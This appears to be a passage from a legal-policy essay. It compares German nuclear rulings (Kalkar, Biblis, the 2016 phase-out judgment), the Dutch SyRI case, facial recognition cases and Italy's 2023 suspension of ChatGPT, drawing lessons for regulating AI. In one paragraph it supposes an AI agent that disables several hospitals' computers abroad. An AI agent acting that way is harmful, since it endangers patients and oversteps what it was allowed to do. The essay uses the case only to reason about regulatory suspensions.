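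Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has taken all the required precautions. If an operator leaves out a necessary backup pump to save money, the resulting danger is not residual, however unlikely an accident may be.

### Why the court gave no figure

The judges held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the possible consequences, the lower it must be. They did not say how low it must be for an accident to count as practically excluded, and they did not require parliament to set a number or list the risks that operators must consider.

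The judges accepted the statute's open wording for several reasons. The risk of a reactor depends on many circumstances that keep changing, and the executive can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can amend a statute. A fixed standard could also make reactors less safe, because an operator that met it would have no legal reason to adopt a better precaution discovered later. For this reason, the court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It also considered some uncertainty unavoidable because human knowledge is limited. In a passage that Kersten quotes, the judges described knowledge from experience as only approximate and open to correction by every new experience.

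If the authorities tolerated one meltdown per reactor in a million years, 400 reactors could have one meltdown every 2,500 years on average, so nobody could check whether reactors met that limit by counting accidents. Engineers have to calculate the risk from the rates of smaller failures. If a cooling pump fails once in a hundred years and each of two backups fails to start once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million years, provided the failures are independent. If one flood can disable all three pumps, the true figure may be closer to the frequency of such floods.

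Without a numerical limit on risk, an authority has more discretion and a citizen has less to rely on in court. The judges partly made up for this by holding that the constitution may oblige parliament to reconsider a decision if new developments call its basis into question, and that all organs of the state must try to recognise possible dangers in time. The court left it to the political branches to predict whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful, since it had no legal criteria for deciding this.

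The builders completed the Kalkar reactor in 1985 but never received an operating licence, because the state's governing party had turned against nuclear power. They abandoned the project in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the reactor.

Courts continued to apply the standard after the reactor was gone, including outside nuclear power. Kersten reports that in 2010 the Constitutional Court applied it to experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and held that current science must rule out a disaster of "apocalyptic" size. Whether a risk counts as residual also depends on the installation. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, held in its *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) that a deliberate plane crash may count as residual risk for the buffer storage areas of a decommissioned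 nuclear plant. The same crash would not necessarily be a residual risk for a running reactor.

### The three-month shutdown of Biblis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within four days the German chancellor and the leaders of five states announced a safety review of all German plants, during which the seven oldest running reactors would be shut down. The press called this the moratorium.

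German states supervise nuclear plants, so each had to issue its own orders. According to Wieland, the federal environment ministry told them to do so on 15 March, and they insisted that it also supply the reasons, which it did in a text sent the next day. On 18 March, the environment ministry of Hesse largely copied that text when it ordered the energy company RWE to stop its Biblis A reactor immediately for three months. It also ordered a halt for the second reactor, Biblis B.

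The ministry relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that allows a temporary halt in case of danger. It argued that a suspicion of danger was enough, and that there was such a suspicion whenever well-founded uncertainty made it impossible to rule out damage completely. It added that, after the events in Japan, the authorities had to check whether the oldest plants faced scenarios nobody had considered before.

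The Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, immediately objected that the authorities needed a comprehensive assessment to establish a suspicion of danger and had not made one for any of the seven reactors. It thought the orders were probably unlawful.

RWE complied with the three-month suspension but also sued. It did not restart Biblis A when the suspension expired in June, and on 6 August a new law ended the plant's right to operate, which made the shutdown permanent.

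### What was wrong with the order

In February 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court held the shutdown unlawful. According to Wieland, the court first objected to the procedure, because the ministry had not formally heard RWE before issuing the order. The ministry had considered a hearing unnecessary because RWE already knew the main points and had commented on them in the media, but the judges disagreed. Media statements are a poor substitute for a hearing because a company cannot respond to the exact reasons for an order it has not yet seen. The ministry also had time to ask RWE for its views, since four days passed between the first announcement and the order.

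The ministry had also failed to show that the statutory conditions for its order were met. There was no concrete danger at Biblis when it issued the order, and its general statement that Fukushima justified a new assessment of risk was too vague to support even a suspicion of danger. To question the existing licence, the ministry needed specific evidence of a change since it was granted. The judges wanted a link between the accident in Japan and the reactor in Hesse, though they did not require proof that an accident was coming. The ministry might have found such a link if, for example, both plants kept their emergency generators where a flood could reach them.

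The judges also found that the Hesse ministry had completely failed to exercise its discretion. A German authority that may order a shutdown but does not have to must consider whether to do so and give its own reasons. The ministry had only pointed to the federal government and the state premiers, who had no legal power to decide on the order. According to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, the states had also acted without independent regulatory advice on the safety of the plants.

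Finally, the order was disproportionate. The ministry had not examined suitability, necessity or balancing. It had also not sufficiently shown that other interests exceptionally outweighed the interest in letting a licensed plant keep running, which the judges regarded as both public and private. A general reassessment of the safety concept could matter to parliament and to future licences, but it could not justify halting a plant that was already licensed.

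In this part of the ruling, the judges faulted the ministry for not weighing the interests and for not showing that safety outweighed the licence. They did not hold that shutting down a reactor for three months for a safety review is always disproportionate. The ministry might have won if it had found a specific weakness at Biblis and explained why engineers could not examine it while the reactor ran. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how much evidence would have been enough.

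In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's complaints against the refusal of leave to appeal. The judgment stood, but the federal judges did not decide the case afresh.

RWE's success did not guarantee other companies any money. EnBW shut two reactors under a nearly identical order, never challenged it, and later claimed 261 million euros in damages (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). The regional court in Bonn considered the order unlawful but dismissed the claim, because German law normally requires a company to challenge an unlawful order before claiming damages. A lawsuit would have automatically suspended the order, so EnBW could have kept the reactors running. The court did not accept fear of losing customers or damaging the company's image as an excuse for not suing.

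### The phase-out that parliament chose

The law that ended operation at Biblis was one of several changes in German nuclear policy. In 2002 parliament decided to end nuclear power and gave each plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. In December 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by twelve years on average. After Fukushima, parliament cancelled the extension and, for the first time, set closing dates. Power Magazine reported that eight of the country's 17 reactors had to stay shut and the other nine had to close by the end of 2022.

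Subsidiaries of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). They argued that parliament had extended the plants' operating lives because it considered the residual risk acceptable, then reversed itself within months without learning of any new danger. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) accepted the factual part of this argument but upheld most of the law. By then almost everyone agreed that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German plants.

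Removing residual risk as quickly as possible was a legitimate aim, even if the only reason was that politicians were no longer willing to accept that risk. Closing the plants earlier was also plainly suitable. The companies could not defeat the law by pointing to reactors just across the border, because parliament may reduce the danger at home even if it cannot remove the danger from abroad. On necessity, extra safety equipment could not have achieved the aim equally well because, as Wieland had pointed out, it would have left some residual risk. When the aim is to remove a risk altogether, the necessity test rules out very little, so the result depends almost entirely on balancing.

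The companies bore a large burden, losing rights to generate more than 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity, almost twice what remained of their 2002 allowances when the extension took effect. But parliament had granted the extra amount for reasons of energy and climate policy, and the companies had given nothing in return. They had held the extra amount for only three months when the government announced the moratorium, which was too little time to plan their business around it. Cancelling the extension meant that the public would live with each plant's residual risk for an average of twelve fewer years. The court found that this benefit clearly outweighed the companies' loss and that parliament could cancel the extension without compensation.

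The judges allowed parliament to respond to public fear. When a technology has an extremely low probability of causing an extremely large accident, how much risk to accept depends on political judgement and public acceptance. Parliament may therefore take into account an event that only makes people more aware of such a risk. But a serious interference with fundamental rights still needs weighty reasons, based on dangers that can realistically be recognised among the fears. A change in public opinion alone will often not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys protected investments.

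The law failed the proportionality test where the companies had stronger grounds for relying on earlier law. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up large parts of their 2002 allowances before their plants had to close, while their competitors had more than enough capacity to use theirs. Those allowances deserved stronger protection, partly because parliament had granted them to make the original phase-out proportionate. The law also made no provision for investments that companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. The court left the closing dates in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct both faults.

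In 2012, Kersten had raised a different objection to the closing dates, asking why people should put up with nuclear power for another ten years if it was too dangerous for Germany. One answer is that a small risk adds up. If the chance of a meltdown is the same every year, closing a plant twelve years early removes twelve years' worth of that chance, even if the risk in any single year was tolerable. A gradual phase-out makes sense on that view, but it wouldn't if parliament believed that an accident was likely next month.

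### Who may stop tolerating a risk

The Biblis order and the phase-out had the same cause, and nobody had found a new danger at a German plant in either case. The order failed and most of the phase-out law survived because the ministry and parliament had different tasks. The ministry had to apply an existing statute to one licensed plant, so it had to establish facts about that plant. Parliament could change the statute. The Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law imposes no separate duty on parliament to investigate facts or state reasons, although a law's content must still be proportionate.

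A neighbour therefore cannot force the state to close a plant because of a residual risk, and an authority cannot treat that risk as a new danger merely because people have become more afraid of it. But companies have no permanent right to impose the risk, and parliament can decide that society will no longer bear it. Wieland went further and argued that after Fukushima an accident no longer seemed practically excluded, partly because many German reactors could not withstand a deliberate plane crash. If that was right, the state's duty to protect required it to act. The court did not need to go that far, since it was enough that parliament was free to act.

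Suppose that an AI agent made by one company disables the computers of several hospitals abroad, and an authority in Europe orders three other companies to suspend their agents for three months while it reviews them. This would resemble the Biblis order. The German ruling does not bind an authority that applies the AI Act, but its demands are sensible. The authority should let each company respond, even if it can allow only a day, and name the fault that the other agents may share. A test in which those agents take the same harmful steps would be much better evidence of a shared fault than the fact that they are also agents. The authority should also ask whether the agents could keep running without access to outside networks during the review. It has to decide for itself even if a minister has already announced the suspension on television.

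RWE had a licence, and Hesse needed a reason to override it. The provider of a general-purpose AI model would be worse off in this respect, because it has no such approval and cannot argue that an authority has already examined the model and accepted its remaining risks. But without a licensing procedure, the provider has also never had to prove that a catastrophe is practically excluded.

The developer of an AI model probably could not prove today that the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low enough to be acceptable. Reactor engineers have failure rates for pumps and valves, and they know the physics that connects one failure to the next. AI developers can count how often a model gives a dangerous answer in tests, but the model may behave differently outside them, and developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. The model's failures are also not independent.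 Just as one flood can disable all of a reactor's pumps, one way round the safeguards can cause many failures, because the user who finds it can use it again and pass it on to thousands of others.

A provider should therefore not be able to call a risk "residual" when nobody can estimate its probability. A risk is residual only if the provider has taken every precaution known to science and scientists can then practically exclude an accident, which they can't do without such an estimate. An authority therefore has good reason to demand tests, and to restrict a model's most dangerous uses if the tests reveal a plausible route to catastrophe. It still can't suspend every advanced model on this ground, because the EU's rule against purely hypothetical risk applies.

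A legislature would have more freedom. It could decide that society will not accept a certain kind of AI system until developers can estimate its risks better, and the 2016 judgment suggests that lawmakers would not have to wait for an accident. Two features of that case weaken the comparison. The Constitutional Court has long treated nuclear law as an exception that justifies departing from principles it applies elsewhere, and it has not said that AI belongs in the same category. The German parliament had also decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power, so the judges reviewed only a faster exit. A sudden ban on a technology that lawmakers had encouraged companies to build would disappoint stronger expectations and might need a transition period or compensation.

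Legislation is slow, so an authority may be tempted to suspend an AI system to keep it out of use until lawmakers decide. The Biblis order had that effect. It expired in June 2011, and RWE did not restart the reactor in the seven weeks before the new law took effect. By the time the Hesse court ruled against the ministry, the plant had been out of operation for almost two years.

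## Government use of SyRI and live facial recognition

A welfare office or police force that runs its own system has to justify using it, whereas at Biblis the state of Hesse had to justify stopping a private company's reactor. Courts in The Hague, London and Strasbourg have decided such cases under the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds all EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom. A state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society", a condition that covers balancing as well as necessity.

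### How SyRI worked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Dutch agencies had linked their files for years before SyRI had its own legislation in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their registered living situation, because someone who uses almost no water may be living at another address.

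The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a SyRI project ran:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to apply SyRI.
2. A foundation that exchanges data for municipalities combined their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
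3. It checked the coded files against a risk model, a list of indicators that each carried points. The less likely an indicator was to occur, the more points it carried.
4. If someone's points reached a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the data and passed them on to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided whether the person was worth investigating.
5. The minister sent the agencies a risk report on each person selected, and kept it on a register for up to two years. The police and prosecutors could ask for it too.

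A risk report did not establish fraud, so the agencies still had to investigate. The agencies could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, debts, pensions, education, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to think of personal data that the list left out. After 2014 the government launched five projects, including two in Rotterdam, one in Haarlem and one in Capelle aan den IJssel. It confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

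The government kept secret the risk model, indicators and data used in each project because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It published only a few examples of indicators, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. It announced each project in the official gazette but had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed.

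### What the Hague court could not check

An association of human-rights lawyers, several privacy groups and a trade union sued the Dutch state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the court readily accepted the system's aim of combating fraud. Social security depends on public money and public support, and the state estimated welfare fraud alone at €500 million to €1 billion.

The claimants argued that SyRI was unsuitable because its projects had produced nothing, and unnecessary because stricter checks when people applied for benefits would be enough. The judges rejected both arguments and resolved gaps in the evidence against the claimants. They held that a state does not have to prove in advance that such an instrument works, and that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks would deal with enough of the fraud.

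The lack of information about SyRI's risk model counted against the state when the judges balanced the competing interests. The state described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn by itself. The judges were prepared to assume that it did not yet use deep learning, but they noted that the legislation would have allowed it. They could not verify how the decision tree worked, where the indicators came from or how the inspectorate had validated them. Residents could not verify this either, so they could hardly contest a risk report.

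SyRI's secrecy mattered most to the question of discrimination. The claimants argued that using SyRI only in poor districts would confirm those districts' bad reputation. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 households, and 2% of the households in each commit fraud. An agency that searches only one district may find up to 200 cases there and none in the other, although fraud is equally common in both. The court did not consider selecting poor districts disproportionate in itself, and it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. But the model might have linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The analysts' check for errors did not reassure the judges, because the analysts' method was also secret.

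No independent body had reviewed a SyRI project as a whole before it began. Each agency judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the advisory group consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had not carried out a privacy assessment for each project, though this would have required only five. The judges concluded that the legislation did not strike a fair balance.

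The judges did not require the government to publish everything. Other legal safeguards, perhaps including an inspection of the model by independent experts, could have compensated for the secrecy. The judges also distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch courts had allowed agencies to compare a few kinds of data using objective criteria. A smaller and better-documented system could therefore have passed the court's review.

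The court declared the provisions on SyRI not binding, which ended the system, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. The court left in force the general provision that lets the agencies exchange data to fight fraud. It condemned the SyRI legislation only "in its current form", so parliament remained free to legislate again with better safeguards.

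### The facial recognition trial in South Wales

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed people in the street or at large events, and software compared measurements of their faces with those on a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to send colleagues. If a face matched no one on the watchlist, the software immediately deleted its measurements. The software may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people who did not interest the police.

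Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near the cameras in Cardiff. The system produced ten possible matches on a shopping street in December 2017. Eight were correct and two led to arrests. At an arms fair the following March, it recognised someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier.

In *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal used four questions much like those of EU law. Bridges contested only the answer to the last question, on balancing, so the court did not have to decide whether ordinary police work would have found the same people. He lost on this point. The software had processed his face for a moment, and no officer had seen his data or spoken to him. His lawyers wanted the court to count everyone the cameras had scanned, but the judges replied that balancing was "not a question of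 simple multiplication" and that a negligible effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too.

This reasoning is lopsided because it compares the benefit to a whole community with the burden on one man. Mass scanning can also lead people to avoid protests where they expect cameras, an effect that no single scan has. The judges accepted that a court may have to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy, but they treated Bridges's case as a complaint about two particular days.

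The trial was still unlawful. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference was not in accordance with the law. The police had wrongly assumed in their data protection assessment that they were not infringing Article 8. They had also never properly examined whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, although British equality law requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries.

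The police had tried to answer the last point with statistics. One of their officers reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias, because about 98% of both the true and the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north Europeans. But he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. If people outside that group made up 1.5% of the crowd, the software was equally unreliable for both groups, but if they made up only 0.5%, they were about three times as likely to cause a false alert. The police could not find out the crowd's actual makeup because they had deleted the data to protect people's privacy.

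The manufacturer treated the details of the faces it had used to train the software as a trade secret. The judges thought this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to check for bias. Nobody had shown that this particular software was biased, but the judges said that relying on that lack of evidence without having looked for any was "to put the cart before the horse". BASF had similarly won its case over fipronil because the Commission had skipped an assessment that might have supported its own position.

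### London's policy and the questions left open

South Wales Police did not appeal. A force that wanted to use live facial recognition could meet most of the objections by writing clearer rules and testing its software. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in September 2024, and the High Court upheld it on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

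The policy allows live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where the police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. According to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the police find crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and selecting those whose crime rates over three years are in the top quarter for the local command area. They also draw on operational experience, which the judges accepted because it meant the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

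In February 2024 the software wrongly matched one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. But he and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued only that the policy gave the police too much discretion. Because they did not challenge its proportionality, the judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked.

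Supporters of the technology can thus cite the judgment to show that the rules are clear, but not that using the technology is proportionate. Page adds that the court did not settle whether the policy leads to discrimination or how it would apply to permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the police planned to put cameras on fixed structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. These figures are evidence of suitability. To judge necessity, a court would also need to know how many of those arrests the police would have made without the cameras. For balancing, it would need to know how many people they stopped by mistake.

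### The arrest of a protester in Moscow

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and identified him in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station. A court fined him about 283 euros for not notifying the authorities of a demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

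Glukhin believed that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to locate him through live cameras. He could not prove it because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges asked the government whether the police had used it, and the government did not answer. The judges accepted Glukhin's account because the government offered no other explanation for the rapid identification and had defended the arrest by citing the decree on the cameras in the underground.

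The judges required a high level of justification for facial recognition, and the highest for live use. They had strong doubts about the Russian rules, which did not limit what the police could use the technology for or whom they could target. But they decided the case on whether its use was necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, so there was no "pressing social need" to process his biometric data in order to find and punish him.

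The judges expressly left open whether the police may use facial recognition in other cases. Bridges and Glukhin both concerned live cameras in public places, but the burdens on the two men were very different. The Welsh police discarded Bridges's data almost at once, whereas the Russian police used Glukhin's to arrest him for expressing an opinion. A ban on using the system against peaceful protesters would have prevented that without switching off the cameras.

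### The effect of missing evidence

Suppose a public hospital uses a company's AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and nobody has tested whether it underrates older people's symptoms. If a patient challenges the hospital, the hospital has to justify using the system, and the lack of testing weakens its case. If a regulator orders the company to suspend the system everywhere and the company challenges the order, the regulator has to justify the suspension, and its case is the one weakened by the lack of testing. Both challenges could succeed, and the public hospital would then have to stop using a system that private clinics could go on using.

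That result fits the difference in burden. When a hospital stops using a product, the company loses one customer, while a suspension shuts the company out of the whole market. A government can therefore stop using a doubtful system long before it has enough evidence to order everyone else to stop.

The Hague judges counted the state's refusal to disclose what it knew about SyRI against it, though they did not require it to prove that the system worked. In Bridges, the judges objected that the police had not tried to find out whether their software was biased by race or sex. Courts seem to be stricter about gaps in evidence that the state could have closed. It would be fair to apply the same standard to a regulator that could have tested the hospital software itself but did not.

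Often only the company can supply the missing evidence. A police force can refuse to buy software unless the manufacturer allows independent tests. A regulator is not a customer, so it needs a legal power to demand access, and it should use that power before it orders a suspension. If the company refuses, a court could draw conclusions from its silence, as the judges did in Glukhin. But the Russian government's silence in that case helped to prove that the police had used facial recognition, not that the technology was dangerous, and a company may have honest reasons to protect a trade secret. A refusal alone would therefore hardly justify withdrawing a system. If there were also specific signs of harm, such as triage software wrongly sending several older patients to the back of the queue, the refusal could help justify restricting the system to patients under 65 until the company allows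 the test.

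## The suspensions of ChatGPT in Italy and TikTok in New Caledonia

A regulator can also suspend a system before investigating it. Italy's data protection authority did this with ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the chatbot came out, and the service stayed off in Italy for four weeks. No court has ruled on whether that suspension was proportionate. The closest ruling comes from France, where the government blocked the video platform TikTok in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots in 2024. France's highest administrative court later reviewed that decision.

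### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other users' chat histories and personal information. OpenAI, the American company that runs the chatbot, repaired it. Ten days later the president of the Italian authority, the Garante (2023), signed an urgent order against the company, using a rule that lets him act alone when the full panel cannot meet in time. The leak does not appear among the order's grounds, which concern the way ChatGPT worked every day:

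- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13, so children could receive answers unsuited to their age.

The authority considered these to be breaches of five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, as Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*.

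Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives national authorities a range of powers, from warnings and reprimands to fines. Under point (d) they can order a company to bring its data processing into line with the law. Under point (f) they can limit the processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it. The Garante used point (f) and ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy at once, until the investigation led to a further decision. It did not tell the company to switch off ChatGPT. But a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked everyone in Italy. (The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 also began as a partial order and ended in a total shutdown.)

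Under the preamble to the GDPR, a regulator's measures must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and the company has a right to be heard beforehand. The Italian order against ChatGPT contains very little on proportionality. In one sentence, the regulator explains that the limit covered everyone's data, not only children's, because OpenAI could not tell which users were children and the other breaches affected everyone. The order contains no comparison with milder measures and no assessment of how the halt would harm users. OpenAI had 20 days to justify itself, but only after the order took effect.

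The ministry in Hesse lost the Biblis case partly because of similar omissions. The Garante had stronger grounds, since it alleged specific breaches by OpenAI, while the ministry had found nothing wrong at the Biblis reactor. Still, ten days had passed since the leak, and the Garante could have emailed OpenAI to ask whether the company could add an age check within the week. OpenAI had 60 days to appeal, but ChatGPT was back before the deadline.

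### The conditions for the return

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the authority. After a videoconference on 5 April, the company wrote twice, promising to cooperate and asking the authority to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then used the milder power in point (d) to set nine requirements, which the table groups by deadline.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
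|---|---|
| Explain on its website how it uses personal data for training, and show users this notice before they register or return | 30 April |
| Let people in Italy, including those who do not use ChatGPT, object to the use of their data | 30 April |
| Let them correct false information about themselves or, if that is technically impossible, have their data erased | 30 April |
| Rely on consent or legitimate interest, and no longer on its contract with users, when it trains on their data | 30 April |
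| Ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who give an age that is too low | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for proper age verification | 31 May, with a start by 30 September |

The suspension was to end as soon as OpenAI met the requirements due on 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as ANSA reported in *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Some of the changes also applied outside Italy, including a form that all European users could use to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

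In its April decision, the authority set out exactly what OpenAI had to do to end the suspension, which it had not done in its March order. The April decision also weakens the case for having suspended the whole service. A 12-year-old could pass the new age check by typing a false age, and the authority was prepared to accept this for up to five months. If that risk was acceptable from the end of April, the authority could perhaps have accepted it in March too and given OpenAI a short deadline to add the same check.

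The best defence of the suspension is that it pressured OpenAI into making the changes due by 30 April within a month, though the company still had to run the information campaign and introduce proper age verification. Making a company comply with the law is a legitimate aim. But the Garante did not try a two-week deadline backed by the threat of suspension, which might have produced the same changes. The suspension stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from people in Italy, but it could do little about training that had already happened. The model kept whatever it had learned about Italians, and people in other countries could still ask it about them.

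### The fine and the question of jurisdiction

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that the company had failed to report the leak to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not properly informed people and had not checked users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run the campaign required in 2023. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on the condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

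The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company operating across the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante formally opened its case, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet made its final decision when the subsidiary was recognised.

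She therefore did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections, including its claim that the information campaign was disproportionate. It remains undecided whether OpenAI committed the breaches it was fined for. The lawsuit did not concern the suspension.

The judgment does affect any new suspension. As the judge noted, Article 66 of the GDPR still lets a national authority take interim measures when it urgently needs to protect people, even if another country's authority is in the lead. These measures apply only on the authority's own territory and can last at most three months. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised lead authority, so the Garante could issue an order without an end date. An urgent Italian order against ChatGPT today would normally need an end date.

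### What the suspension cost and whether it held

Because the order came without warning and applied to one country, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the public, dated records of each programmer's activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If output changed after the suspension among Italian programmers but not among similar programmers elsewhere, the suspension was probably the cause.

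*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published within weeks of Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, covers more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half on the first two working days after the suspension. There was no significant difference over the next three. However, only about one user in forty releases software on a normal day, and broader measures of output did not change significantly.

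A larger version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found a different effect. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the suspension with four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. Programmers resolved fewer reported faults and other open tasks, but this result became weaker when the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. But less experienced programmers were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of roughly 23%, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these programmers proposed.

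One possible explanation is that ChatGPT often produced faulty code in early 2023 and beginners lost time on mistakes they could not spot. If so, the suspension did little harm to some of the people it restricted, and may even have helped them. But programmers could still use rival tools such as GitHub Copilot, and the study covered less than a week. Its result would be a poor guide to the harm from suspending a much better coding system that a company had built into its daily work.

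The two economists also looked at how people bypassed the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Zurich. On the first working day, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than searches in other EU countries would have predicted, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. Nobody knows how many of these people reached ChatGPT, since those who searched for a VPN may not have used one.

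A measure can be suitable even if some people get round it, because it only has to contribute to its aim. But it matters who gets round it. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people probably used them mainly at home. The block may therefore have worked better for office workers than for teenagers with their own laptops, although protecting children was one of its main purposes. People who got round it also gave OpenAI their data without any of the safeguards the authority wanted.

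A second study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), estimated a much larger cost. It matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, and treated firms in information and professional services as the most exposed to ChatGPT. During the four-week suspension, the shares of exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse, relative to other Italian firms, than expected from the matched firms' shares. Smaller and younger firms also did about 7% worse than larger and older ones.

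A loss of 9% is too large to result from four weeks without a chatbot. If investors value a firm at fifteen times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should reduce its value by only about half a percent. Investors may have expected stricter regulation of AI in Italy for years, which would fit the finding that the shares had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Some other event may also have hurt these firms. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so investors may have expected some firms to gain from what others lost.

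The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. During the suspension, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate. These harms are smaller than a 9% fall in a firm's value, but easier to trace to the loss of the chatbot.

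A court would need more than these results to apply a balancing test, because neither study measured how many children stayed away from ChatGPT or how much personal data the order protected. The authority could have asked OpenAI for the number of new Italian accounts per week and a sample survey of users' ages. Even rough figures would have shown whether the halt protected thousands of children or hundreds of thousands.

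### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. In February 2023 it stopped the American company Luka from processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and Replika had no real age check. In 2025 it fined Luka five million euros.

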